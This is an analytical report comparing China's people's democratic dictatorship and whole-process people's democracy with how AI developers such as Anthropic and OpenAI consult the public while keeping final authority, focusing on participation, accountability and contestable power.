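# People's Democratic Dictatorship as a Model for AI Governance: Participation, Accountability and Contestable Power

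## The comparison and the terms it needs

People's democratic dictatorship is China's constitutional name for its form of state. It combines democracy for "the people" with coercion of their enemies, both under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, which has governed the country since 1949. Since 2019 the Party has taught a companion doctrine, whole-process people's democracy, under which people take part in elections, consultation, decisions, management and supervision while the Party leads throughout. Chinese officials present this as democracy in the full sense of the word. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China: Democracy That Works* (2021) opens by calling democracy "a common value of humanity".

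AI governance, a much younger subject, covers the rules and bodies that shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Its central actors are a few AI developers, companies that train and control advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their choices about what a model will refuse to do, or when to release it, affect people who never chose these companies and may never use their products. The developers ask some of those people for their views but keep the final decision. This report compares AI governance with people's democratic dictatorship because the Communist Party claims to have made a broadly similar arrangement work for a country of 1.4 billion people.

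### Power that nobody voted for

In November 2025 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). In the same interview, he told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. Three months later, he said on a podcast that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

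One such decision concerned Claude's values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for the model, which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), treats as a founding text for how the system is to understand itself and its obligations. The historian Jill Lepore saw in it a "striking transfer of public responsibility" from constitutional government to private firms, as Lepore (2026) put it in *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?*

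AI developers do ask for advice. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI paid for research on democratic procedures. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reviews the work of the ten teams OpenAI funded. Cohen and Suzor worry that in such programmes the company decides who takes part, which questions are open and which recommendations are feasible. The 2026 constitution came with a looser invitation, in which Anthropic hoped that "an external community can arise to critique documents like this". Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues responded with a critique, *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*. An invitation of this kind does not oblige the company to reply.

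### What "having a say" can mean

"Having a say" can mean several things. Suppose the manager of a rented apartment building wants to close the laundry room. She asks tenants for their views on a form and at a meeting, then does what she thinks best. This is procedural participation, because the tenants took part in set steps of the decision but had no power over its outcome. The form and the meeting are consultation, because she asked for views that she was free to reject. If a tenant changed the manager's mind with a good argument, without threats or payment, that was deliberation.

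Now suppose so many tenants object that she leaves the laundry open. She has been responsive because she did what people asked, perhaps from kindness or from fear of empty flats, but she can still close the room next year. She becomes accountable when she must explain herself to somebody, such as a housing inspector, who can judge the explanation and fine her. Her power becomes contestable when people she does not control can challenge the closure, reverse it or replace her.

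A manager can have one of these qualities without the others. An attentive manager may please every tenant for twenty years without being accountable to anyone. An accountable manager may pay the fine for closing the laundry and still keep it shut. A tenants' committee with the right to overrule the manager changes little if she appoints its members.

Technology companies also cause confusion when they describe wider access to AI as "democratizing" it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues object in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that democracy means deciding together on questions of public concern. In the building, wider access would give every tenant a laundry key, but the manager would still decide whether the laundry stays.

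Cohen and Suzor argue that contestable power is more responsive because the prospect of a challenge is a large part of what keeps power-holders listening. If they are right, responsiveness without contest should be fragile, or at least depend on some other pressure. China is a good place to test this, since its rulers consult a great deal and permit no rival.

### The Chinese institutions in brief

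The Communist Party holds a monopoly on political power, and organised opposition to it is illegal. Beneath it, the National People's Congress is the top legislature and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference is the top advisory body. Their annual meetings, the "Two Sessions", bring thousands of deputies and members to Beijing. In *How China's path of democracy safeguards people's rights and interests*, the state broadcaster CGTN presents these meetings as the embodiment of whole-process people's democracy.

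China also has eight legal minor parties, among them the China Democratic League and the Jiusan Society, which China Daily lists in *White paper elaborates on China's political party system*. They do not compete for power with the Communist Party of China (CPC). In the official wording quoted by CGTN (2021), they "accept the leadership of the CPC and support its ruling status". China Daily reports the government's position that they are neither an opposition nor bystanders, and that they put forward candidates for leading posts, comment on major policies and help to draft laws. In one chapter heading of the State Council Information Office's *China's Political Party System* (2021), the CPC "consults with" the other parties. In another it "supports" them in conducting democratic oversight, so the party being overseen also supports the oversight.

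### Matching the parts

| In the People's Republic | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The Communist Party, which leads and faces no rival for office | The executives, and whoever appoints them |
| The people, in whose name the Party governs | Stakeholders: anyone whose interests the developer's decisions affect, users or not |
| The consultative conference and the minor parties | Outside experts and critics whom the company invites to comment |
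| Public consultation on laws and policies | Surveys, citizens' assemblies and calls for input |
| Party leadership as the guarantee that power serves the people | The company's mission as the guarantee that AI serves humanity |

The match is closest in the last row, where the assurance on both sides rests on who holds power and what they intend. *White paper expounds on China's whole-process people's democracy* (2021), a summary by the National People's Congress, calls Party leadership the "fundamental guarantee" of the whole system, on the grounds that so large a country needs robust central leadership to represent everyone. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the founders of both companies feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI and declared that only their own laboratories could develop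 it in humanity's interest.

The second row fits less well because "the people" in Chinese doctrine is a political category that excludes enemies, whereas a developer's stakeholders have no such boundary. But a developer sets one whenever it picks a sample. For example, the 1,000 people who voted on Claude's rules all lived in the United States, although Claude also has users in other countries.

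China's one-party state has more developed consultation channels than the private AI developers. Its assemblies meet every year and its minor parties have a fixed place in the system, while the developers' programmes have mostly been pilots and one-off grants. Cohen and Suzor found that real openings for the public in commercial AI development were "still scarce".

### Where the match fails

A state has police, whereas an AI developer can close a critic's account or dismiss an employee but cannot imprison anyone. Lawfare, an American magazine on law and security, describes a Halloween in Shanghai when people wore costumes mocking state policies and witnesses saw the authorities break up crowds and make arrests. The next year the city confined the festivities to designated venues. Lawfare adds that some criticism of AI does circulate in China, for instance about lost jobs or scams, especially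 when speakers frame it as a contribution to responsible governance. The power to arrest critics affects how to interpret the results of a consultation as well as how to judge whoever runs it. People who stay silent in a Chinese consultation may be afraid, while those who don't answer a company's survey are more probably indifferent.

Users can also leave. Someone who dislikes Claude's rules can quickly switch to a rival, which puts commercial pressure on the developer that citizens cannot put on a ruling party. But this protects only customers, while Cohen and Suzor's "public stakeholders" include anyone outside the firm whom its products affect. A translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot cannot respond by cancelling a subscription, and neither can a household near a new data centre. The developer's power over these people is more like a government's than a shop's, although several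 companies share that power and none of them governs their lives as a whole.

The largest difference is that a company is subject to the law. In the summer of 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). No body in China can impose such controls on the Communist Party. The episode is limited evidence of accountability to the public, though, because the people the models affect had no part in it beyond voting for president. The law also protects developers. McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe a broad federal effort to dictate the values in AI models, and argue that rules on the contents of documents like Claude's constitution would raise problems under the First Amendment's guarantee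 of free speech.

How much the legal difference between an AI company and a ruling party matters depends on whether the law can continue to restrain the company. Boards, lawsuits, regulators and competitors restrain drug companies and nuclear operators well enough. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped to design oversight at Meta, argues that an AI developer with a decisive lead in capability could outthink its regulators and outmanoeuvre its competitors, so outsiders must set the constraints before then. If he is right, the comparison with a ruling party becomes closer as the technology improves. Otherwise it remains loose, because courts and legislatures still have authority over the company.

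### Earlier versions of the comparison

Several writers have likened technology companies to undemocratic governments, mostly without China in mind. The comparison closest in structure to the one made here is Pozen (2018), *Authoritarian Constitutionalism in Facebookland*, published by the Knight Institute. Pozen was answering a suggestion that Facebook's rules on speech resemble the common law, which judges build up case by case. A common-law system has independent tribunals, written decisions and binding precedent, none of which Facebook had at the time. Facebook was closer to what the legal scholar Mark Tushnet calls absolutist constitutionalism, in which a single decision-maker consults widely, generally respects civil liberties, and then decides alone. Pozen's example is a graphic photograph of the Boston Marathon bombing, which moderators removed under the rules and unnamed executives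 restored because it was newsworthy. The executives may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could have made them decide otherwise.

Hall makes the same complaint about Anthropic and compares the company to Frederick the Great, the reforming king of eighteenth-century Prussia. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it. Frederick's tolerance did not bind his successors, and Hall expects a company's good intentions to last no better after a stock-market listing or a change of leader. Klaassen and Schroeder likewise argue in Lawfare that Anthropic's framing overstates the document's legitimacy and obscures who holds power over Claude's behaviour.

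The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* describes the American workplace as a communist dictatorship. Its rulers own all the productive assets, plan production centrally and punish disobedience with dismissal, which Anderson compares to exile. Workers can leave, but mostly for another firm of the same kind. Anderson is writing about employees, though, who take orders from their employer, whereas an AI developer gives no orders to the public.

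Only the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer comes near to proposing the comparison with Chinese doctrine. His commentary *Open AI* (Backer, 2026) calls OpenAI's April 2026 proposals for industrial policy "the American analogue" to China's modernisation of Leninist democracy and refers readers to his study of whole-process people's democracy. He sees in the proposals a vanguard of technology leaders, a state that listens to them, and a consultative coalition beneath. He does not match these parts to Chinese counterparts or test the parallel, and he leaves the verdict to the reader. A year earlier, *Liberal Democratic Leninism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Backer, 2025) drew a similar parallel with the US government's technology policy, so his target is elite leadership of development in general more than the way companies gather opinions.

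Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal, but the developers would surely reject the comparison. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". In a passage that Backer (2026) reproduces in *Science Fiction Double Feature*, the company says democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules of AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses Anthropic of admiring the Party, but it leaves open how far elected governments actually direct what the company does.

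A detailed comparison therefore has to draw on two separate literatures, one by political scientists on what consultation achieves in China under a party that cannot lose office, and one by scholars of technology companies on what public input achieves when the public cannot remove the executives. Cohen and Suzor take their theory from Robert Dahl and Philip Pettit, who wrote about how citizens in democracies check their rulers.

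### Three ways to use a model

Calling the Chinese system a usable model for AI governance could mean that it offers a justification for keeping control. On this reading, power that serves the people needs no rival, and a careful, well-meaning developer may keep the last word for the same reason. The argument depends on whether good results and public approval can make up for the absence of any challenge. Schneier and Sanders think both companies have already failed this test, because market incentives turned them into guardians of investor value.

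"Model" could also mean a set of techniques. A company might copy the practice of consulting at every stage of a decision, or of giving outside groups a permanent seat, while rejecting every claim the Party makes for itself. The value of the model then depends on whether the techniques change decisions, and whether they would still do so in an organisation without the Party's hierarchy and police behind them.

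The Chinese case could instead serve as a warning about how much participation an organisation can arrange without making its power contestable. The warning applies even if officials and executives listen sincerely. It also applies if the participation techniques work, since a more responsive ruler may face less demand for a check on its power. A developer can answer the warning by naming a person or body outside its control that can overrule its leaders.

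## People's democratic dictatorship: undivided power in the people's name

On 30 June 1949, three months before he proclaimed the People's Republic, Mao Zedong published *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship* for the Communist Party's twenty-eighth anniversary. The essay describes the state the Party was about to found, partly by answering imaginary critics. When one accuses the Communists of being dictators, Mao (1949) replies, "My dear sirs, you are right, that is just what we are."

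He defines "the people" at that time as four classes: workers, peasants, small property owners in the towns, and the "national bourgeoisie", roughly the Chinese capitalists without close ties to foreign powers or the old regime. These classes would rule over their enemies, who were the landlords, the capitalists who had grown rich through the state, and the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that Mao's armies were defeating in a civil war. The people would vote, speak and form associations. Their enemies would lose the vote and the right to speak, and the state would force them to work if they refused.

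"Dictatorship" here is the Marxist term for one class's rule over another, which is why Mao could readily accept the word. He argued that the Western critics who accused the Party of dictatorship practised it themselves on behalf of the bourgeoisie, while China's would at least belong to the majority, since workers and peasants made up 80 to 90 per cent of the population. But his closing formula puts the state under the leadership of the working class "(through the Communist Party)". The workers lead the people and the Party leads for the workers, which leaves the Party with undivided power because the essay includes no way for the workers to choose a different party.

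### From essay to constitution

Article 1 of China's state constitution now defines the country as "a socialist State under the people's democratic dictatorship", in the English text by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature (*Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The article also prohibits any organisation or individual from disrupting the socialist system. Article 2 assigns all power to the people, who exercise it through the people's congresses.

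Until 2018 the constitution mentioned the Communist Party only in its preamble. That March the National People's Congress added a sentence to Article 1 that makes the Party's leadership the "defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics". Deputies passed the full set of amendments by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has legal force, according to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018). If it does, the new sentence only repeated existing law, but if it does not, the sentence gave one-party rule constitutional force for the first time and made competitive multi-party politics unconstitutional. Either way, Article 1 already banned disrupting the socialist system and now defines that system by the Party's leadership, so an organised challenge to the Party is easy to treat as an attack on the state.

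### How views go up and orders come down

The Party claims to listen to the people it rules through the mass line, which Mao (1943) summed up in *Some Questions Concerning Methods of Leadership* as "from the masses, to the masses". In this theory, leaders collect people's "scattered and unsystematic" ideas and study them to form coherent policies. They take these policies back and explain them until people "embrace them as their own" and act on them. Leaders then judge from the results whether the ideas were right, and repeat the process.

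Suppose farmers in a county complain about water. Some want a new canal, others want the upstream villages to take less, and a few want the official in charge dismissed. The county's Party committee hears these complaints, decides that the underlying problem is poor scheduling, and sends its members out to promote a rota. If the rota fails, the committee learns from the failure and revises it. The farmers supply the information and the labour, and they may well end up with more water. But the committee alone decided what the underlying problem was, and nobody can make it reconsider whether to dismiss the official.

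The Party deliberately leaves that step to its leaders. In 1945 Liu Shaoqi, one of its most senior figures, criticised comrades who had given way to "the erroneous ideas of the masses" and so failed to lead them, and equally those whose slogans were too radical for people to accept. On this account, a good leader stays close to public opinion without obeying it. The current *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023), published by the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, describes the aim as turning "the correct ideas of the Party into the voluntary action of the people". The formal channels that now carry opinion upward, called whole-process people's democracy, rest on this older idea.

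Under democratic centralism, Party members discuss a question freely before a decision, then carry out the decision whether or not they agreed. China Daily's *Party Constitution (Part III)* (2007), an earlier version of the rules, requires individuals to obey the organisation, the minority to obey the majority, lower bodies to obey higher ones, and everyone to obey the Party's leading bodies, the National Congress and the Central Committee. Article 3 of the state constitution applies democratic centralism to state organs too, and since 2020 officials who are not Party members can also face punishment for violating it.

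Many organisations ask for something similar. British cabinet ministers argue in private and defend the result in public, but a minister who cannot accept a decision may resign and campaign against it. Party members who disagree may "make a statement of reservation" and take the matter as high as the Central Committee, provided they resolutely implement the policy in the meantime. They must also oppose "all factional and clique activities", so they cannot organise colleagues around their objection, and a minority has little chance of becoming a majority.

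### The argument for ruling without rivals

Mao never numbered the steps of his argument, but his 1949 essay contains all of them:

1. The Party understands the people's real interests better than its rivals do.
2. The times are too dangerous for divided power.
3. The Party will use its power to serve the people.
4. The Party's rule is temporary, because it is working towards a society that needs no parties.

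The conclusion is that the Party may hold power without rivals.

Mao calls the working class the "most farsighted, most selfless" class and says the bourgeoisie lacks foresight and courage. His evidence is that forty years of revolution under other leaders had failed, while the Communists had come from nothing to the edge of national victory in twenty-eight. This deserved some weight in 1949. A party that had organised millions of peasants through two wars probably did know more about what peasants wanted than the landlords or the Kuomintang did, and the mass line gave it a way to keep learning.

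Winning a war is poor evidence that a party can run an economy, however, and Mao knew it. "We must not pretend to know when we do not know," he wrote, and he urged the Party to learn economics from anyone who understood it. Nine years later, in the Great Leap Forward, the Party set wildly excessive production targets, officials reported harvests that did not exist, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The historian Timothy Cheek (2002), in *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions among the People June 1957*, explains how a claim to superior knowledge can undermine itself. If the Party speaks for scientific truth, anyone who opposes it opposes everything good, yet its leaders knew that they made mistakes and needed accurate reports of them. Cheek compares a government without such feedback to a pilot flying blind. Officials who risk punishment for reporting bad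 news will report good news instead, so the leaders' knowledge becomes less accurate just when they most rely on it.

Without dictatorship, Mao warned in June 1949, "the revolution would fail, the people would suffer, the country would be conquered." The civil war was still going on, and China had recently emerged from a Japanese invasion. Democracies also concentrate power in such conditions. Britain, for example, held no general election between 1935 and 1945. But its House of Commons could still bring down a prime minister in May 1940, which suggests that a country can postpone elections in an emergency without making its leaders irremovable.

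It also matters who decides when the emergency is over. If those in power decide, they can keep using the danger to justify their power after its stated cause is gone. The exploiting classes were the original reason for the dictatorship, and the present preamble states that China has abolished them. It adds that class struggle will continue "within certain bounds for a long time to come", and the Party's own rules state that this struggle "may even grow more pronounced".

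**Service.** The Party professes to have "no special interests of its own" apart from those of the working class and the broadest majority. The best case for believing this is that the Party has strong reasons to behave well. Its rules describe losing touch with the people as its greatest potential danger, and rulers who expect to govern for generations can't simply loot the country and leave. Individual officials have weaker reasons, and Mao complained in one talk of officials who were "afraid of the masses criticizing them", which suggests they had something to protect. The Party supervises its members through its own inspectors and disciplinary system. This often punishes corrupt members, but it cannot help if the leadership's interests diverge from the public's, because the inspectors answer to the leadership.

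**Impermanence.** Mao opens the essay by comparing a party to a man, who grows up, ages and dies. He says that parties and the state will disappear when classes do. When an imagined critic asks whether Communists want to abolish state power, Mao answers, "Yes, we do, but not right now", because imperialism, domestic reaction and classes still exist. The Party thus accepts in principle, as most rulers do not, that its power needs a purpose and should end with it. But it has set no date for giving up power and named nobody to decide when that purpose has been met. The Party's rules put China in the "primary stage of socialism", which "will take over a century", and communism comes at some later point. Meanwhile the state has to grow stronger before it can fade away, which gives the people who run it more to lose.

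Even if all four claims were true today, they would not be enough to justify the Party holding power without rivals. Knowledge and good intentions are reasons to put a group in charge, but not to stop others from removing it if its knowledge becomes outdated or its intentions change. The argument also requires that the claims stay true and that the Party be the only judge of whether they have.

### Deciding who "the people" are

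All four claims refer to the people, and the Party decides who counts as the people. Mao wrote in *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions Among the People* (1957) that the meaning of "the people" varies between countries and periods. He listed who belonged to the people in three successive periods in China, and the table compares these lists with the present preamble. The preamble describes a "united front" of supporters, a closely related idea.

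| Period | Who belonged | Who was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| War against Japan | All classes and groups that opposed the invasion | The invaders, their collaborators and pro-Japanese elements |
| Civil war | All who opposed the enemies of the time | US imperialists, landlords, bureaucrat-capitalists and the Kuomintang |
| "Building socialism", 1957 | All who favoured, supported and worked for socialist construction | Those who resisted the socialist revolution or sabotaged construction |
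| Constitution since 2018 | Socialist working people, "builders of socialism", and patriots who support socialism or work for reunification and national revival | "Forces and elements", at home and abroad, that are hostile to the socialist system and try to undermine it |

A landlord who resisted the Japanese belonged to the people in 1944 and was their enemy by 1948, even though his conduct had not changed. Chinese capitalists were among the people in 1949 and had lost control of their firms by 1956. In 1957 they were still among the people, but Mao warned that their conflict with the workers would become a conflict with the enemy if they did "not accept this policy of ours".

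The test for who belongs to the people also changed. In 1949 it rested mainly on class, which an outsider could at least roughly check by asking who owned land. By 1957 it rested on a person's attitude to the Party's programme, and the present wording keeps that emphasis. When support for the programme decides who belongs, serious opponents are excluded, so the claim that the people support the Party is close to true by definition. High agreement among those who remain is therefore weak evidence of consent.

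A person reclassified as an enemy could lose the vote, freedom of speech and liberty, whereas Mao wanted disputes among the people settled by "discussion, criticism, persuasion and education". He said this in a speech in February 1957, which he published with additions that June. In the spring, the Party invited public criticism of its own conduct. When the criticism went further than the leaders had expected, the Party turned on the critics and labelled hundreds of thousands of people "Rightists". It later conceded that it had labelled far too many. In the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, the Party branded Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, a traitor. He died in custody, and after Mao's death the Party declared the case a frame-up. Mao had admitted in 1957 that campaigns against counter-revolutionaries sometimes mistook good people for bad. Victims had no independent body to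 appeal to, so mistakes were corrected only when the leadership changed its mind.

*The People According to the Chinese Communist Party* (2020) defends the Party's approach. It argues that liberals usually treat "the people" as a non-political fact, while the Party sees that a people is political by nature. It concludes that the mass line and class distinctions are consistent with self-government and not inherently totalitarian. Part of this is hard to deny, because no vote can settle who may vote. Someone has to decide that first, and democracies exclude children, most foreigners and sometimes prisoners. They also exclude political enemies. Mao observed that capitalist countries tolerated communist parties only while they posed no threat, and West Germany had banned its Communist Party the year before he said so. But the West German government had to persuade a constitutional court in a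 case the party could contest, and communists kept their votes after the ban. The defence shows that every state has to decide who counts as the people, but not that the ruling party should be able to change that decision.

### Do AI developers rely on the same premises?

AI developers also point to their expertise and to the dangers of the period. Their claim to knowledge is narrower than the Party's and, within its limits, better supported. The people who trained a model know more than almost anyone about how it works, and outsiders can test many of their claims about it. That expertise doesn't extend to what a model should value or whose interests should prevail in a conflict. Anthropic concedes this in Claude's constitution, writing that the priority it gives its own oversight of the model does not derive from "any special virtue or wisdom" on its part. It bases that priority on the current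 laws and norms that make it responsible for Claude. This basis is much more modest than Mao's, since a legislature can change the law. But it fits poorly with the early conviction of both companies' founders that only their own laboratories could be trusted with the technology.

The closest resemblance is in the appeal to danger. In the same document, Anthropic describes building a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history as "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Many researchers with no stake in the companies share the worry, so the danger is not invented. But like Mao's argument, this one depends on a threat that the speaker helps to assess, and AI developers intensify the race they cite as their reason for taking part. The bet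 justifies Anthropic's presence at the frontier but not its having final authority there, since a regulator could be the one to control a dangerous technology.

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest to the Party's language of service: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." But the charter also promises to "minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders, which implies that they exist, whereas the Party claims to have no interests separate from the people's. Investors give a developer obvious reasons to depart from its mission, which weakens the promise, but they also make the conflict visible, so outsiders know where to look.

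AI developers' promises to hand over power have been vague. In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. No such elections have followed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions, but he has given no timetable for changing this. Neither company draws Mao's conclusion, however. They compete with each other, and Anthropic's stated position is that elected governments should be responsible for the rules of AI. The developers defend temporary control over their own products, which is a far smaller claim than Mao's, although it grows as the products become more important.

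A developer that chooses its stakeholders has some of the Party's power to decide who belongs, but the consequences of exclusion are much milder. When Anthropic polled 1,000 Americans about Claude's rules, people in other countries lost a chance to influence the result, but they kept their votes, their freedom to criticise the company and any legal claims against it. A developer that claims to serve "humanity" can leave its critics out of the sample, but it cannot expel them from the group it claims to serve, as the Party can. However, humanity is too large for anyone to speak for all of it, so the company ends up interpreting its interests.

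The resemblance grows if a company's own consultation becomes the only place where a complaint about its models can have any effect. Today, a freelance illustrator whom a developer never thinks to survey can go to a court, a newspaper or a member of parliament without the developer's permission, whereas a Chinese "Rightist" in 1957 had nowhere comparable to go. If AI developers came to dominate those outside channels, or moved too fast for them, leaving someone out of a consultation would matter much more.

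## Whole-process people's democracy: what it claims and how it operates

In November 2019 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, visited a civic centre in Shanghai's Hongqiao subdistrict, where residents comment on draft laws. During the visit, he called people's democracy "a kind of whole-process democracy". *Understanding the Major Concept of Whole-Process People's Democracy* (Lu Chunlong, 2026), an article for a Party theory journal, traces the doctrine to that remark.

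The National People's Congress wrote "whole-process democracy" into the law on its own organisation in March 2021. Xi added the word "people's" that July, and the government published a white paper in December. *Whole-Process People's Democracy in International Comparison* (Wang Bingquan, 2026) reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, aims to make the doctrine more institutionalised, standardised and procedural. Most of the institutions are much older than the name. The people's congresses date from 1954, and the mass line from before the People's Republic. The doctrine's new claim is that these institutions form a single chain that makes China more democratic than countries that rely on competitive elections.

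### The five links

The State Council Information Office names five links in whole-process people's democracy in its white paper. According to Lu, elections select the people who govern, consultation builds agreement, decision-making sets a plan, management carries it out and supervision checks the results.

| Link | What people can do | Who settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Vote for county and township deputies, or nominate a candidate with ten signatures | Voters, mostly from a list that an election committee has approved |
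| Consultation | Speak at hearings, answer questionnaires, comment online | The office that asked |
| Decision | Send suggestions on draft laws and plans, or vote on some village matters | Legislators and officials, or the villagers on village matters |
| Management | Serve on villagers' and residents' committees or in employees' congresses | Those bodies, under the local Party organisation |
| Supervision | File complaints, report misconduct, sue government offices | Courts, inspectors and congresses, all under Party leadership |

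Residents have the most direct power over local matters. By the end of 2020 every village had a committee elected by villagers, who can also set rules on subjects such as sanitation and neighbourhood security. Supervision also makes lower officials somewhat accountable, because an outsider can start a process that ends in a penalty. Someone who thinks a county office has broken the law can sue it, and a supervisory commission can investigate the official responsible. But this process, like the Party's internal inspections, is of little use against the Party's own leaders.

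### The Party's tests of democracy

Xi set out eight tests of a democratic and effective political system in 2014, and the white paper repeats them. They ask whether:

- leaders succeed one another in an orderly and lawful way;
- all the people can manage public affairs under the law;
- the public can express its demands without hindrance;
- every sector of society can take part in politics;
- the state makes decisions in a rational and democratic way;
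- able people can reach high office through fair competition;
- the governing party acts according to the constitution;
- effective restraints and supervision apply to power.

In 2021 Xi Jinping added that votes matter, but wide participation matters more. He also said that campaign promises matter less than how many of them leaders keep, that written rules matter less than their enforcement, and that democratic procedures for using power matter less than whether the public can really scrutinise and check that power.

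These tests support the doctrine's main criticism of Western systems, that voters there are "awakened only to cast a vote but become dormant afterwards". Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the same complaint in 1762, when he wrote that the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament. The criticism describes a real weakness, since a voter whose party breaks its promises may have to wait years to punish it. But it overlooks the influence voters have between elections. Politicians who know that a vote is coming have a reason to listen, and voters can sue, protest or join a rival party.

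A liberal could accept most of the Party's tests, but none covers whether people can replace the party in power. The first requires only that succession be orderly and lawful. The constitutional amendments of March 2018, which wrote Party leadership into Article 1, also removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi began a third term in 2023. The removal of the limit and the third term both followed the legal procedure, so both pass this test.

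The State Council Information Office also argues that whether a country is democratic should be judged by its own people, not "dictated by a handful of outsiders". The principle is reasonable, but Chinese citizens have no procedure for delivering an unfavourable judgement. Satisfaction surveys come closest, but they have problems too.

Chinese writers admit faults in how the system runs. Lu says it has shortcomings that nobody should ignore, and wants legislators' suggestions to lead to "satisfaction with the result" as well as "satisfaction with the reply". Lu thus concedes that an office can answer a suggestion politely and change nothing. Lu's remedies are better assessment of deputies, better procedures and more law, all under Party leadership.

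### What sympathetic outsiders see in it

*An Important Contribution to Human Political Civilisation* (2026), from the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, collects foreign praise for the doctrine. The chief operating officer of South Africa's National Development Agency, who had visited three Chinese cities during a training course, said the system brings the voices of different groups into local decisions. Shakeel Ramay, an adviser to a development body in Pakistan's parliament, said it carries grassroots views to decision-makers and finds what most of society can agree on. The newspaper chose whom to quote, and some of them had seen China on official visits, so their praise shows what the doctrine's admirers value but not how many informed outsiders agree.

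The Canadian philosopher Daniel A. Bell made a fuller and more independent argument in *The China Model* (2015), before the doctrine was named. In Bell's view, people can judge local candidates and problems well, so they should vote on them. National policy is harder, he argues, and officials who have proved themselves in lower posts may handle it better than politicians who are good at campaigning. This is a better reason than the official texts give for letting people elect a township deputy but not a president. But like Mao's claim that the Party knows best, it does not justify making national leaders irremovable.

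The doctrine's supporters can also point to small results. Xu Bingyan, a 75-year-old resident of Beijing's Shunyi district, said the bus stop outside his estate had no shelter until deputies looked into the problem and raised it with the authorities. The stop now has a shelter, and the estate has more charging points for electric vehicles, according to The Beijing News's *Beijing Votes for New District and Township Deputies* (2026). In the city centre, voters credited their deputies with helping to solve a parking problem. These stories come from election-day coverage in a state-run press, but there is no special reason to doubt that deputies help with problems like these. Political scientists have more systematic evidence on when Chinese officials respond.

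### One bill at a contact point

The Hongqiao civic centre that Xi visited hosts a legislative contact point, an office that gathers local views on national bills. The first of these offices opened in 2015. People's Daily reports that by the end of 2025 the national legislature had 60 of them across all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland, and that provincial and city congresses had set up over 7,800 more.

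In 2022, the Legislative Affairs Commission, which drafts laws for the Standing Committee of the national legislature, sought comments on a draft revision of the Company Law through the Hongqiao office. A Danish businessman who had moved to Shanghai in 1993, the year China passed its first company law, attended the session. He was one of the office's "legislative information officers", local people it can call on for opinions. He was a sensible choice because someone who has run a company under the law for almost thirty years knows which of its rules cause trouble, which a drafter in Beijing may not know.

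Contact points send the views they collect directly to the legislature. The drafters read them alongside comments from ministries, courts, companies and the general public, then decide what to change. The Standing Committee passed the revised law in December 2023. The Danish businessman told People's Daily that knowing his suggestions could enter the lawmakers' deliberations gave him a sense of respect and belonging. The newspaper's account follows his suggestions as far as Beijing but does not record what they were, whether the drafters accepted them or what reasons they gave.

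Perhaps one of his proposals did change the law. Consultation should work well on company law, because the government wants firms to prosper and needs to know what hinders them. Drafters would have less use for a resident's objection to the purpose of a bill, such as one that widened police powers.

Officials also expect the contact points to carry messages from the state to the public. In September 2026 Zhao Leji, the head of the national legislature, urged local congresses to use them to "build broad consensus on legislation", Xinhua reported in *China's top legislator stresses orderly, law-based elections* (2026). The State Council Information Office adds that the contact points are taking on the work of teaching people about the law and encouraging them to obey it. This resembles the mass line, in which leaders also take the finished policy back to the people. People who have helped to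 discuss a law may understand it better and obey it more willingly, but an office that also has to promote the law has less reason to publicise the objections that drafters rejected.

### What the official counts leave out

The government usually reports consultation in totals. By October 2021, the 22 national contact points then operating had passed on nearly 7,800 suggestions about 127 draft laws and plans, an average of roughly 60 each.

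The best-documented case is the Party's proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025. The drafters collected about a million online messages and condensed them into just over 1,000 suggestions. They also sought comments on the draft from selected Party members, retired senior officials and the leaders of the minor parties. They then made 366 changes, which reflected 546 opinions, according to the white paper. For the 15th plan, the reported figures are over 2,100 suggestions and 218 changes. Wang, writing in People's Daily, gives no totals but says the drafters sought public proposals in more than 20 fields.

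These numbers are evidence that officials did a lot of work, but they are poor evidence of public influence. The total of 546 opinions would be the same whether most came from retired ministers or from the online public. It counts a new pension target the same as a stronger adjective in a paragraph about tourism. It also doesn't identify the popular proposals that the drafters rejected or the changes they would have made anyway.

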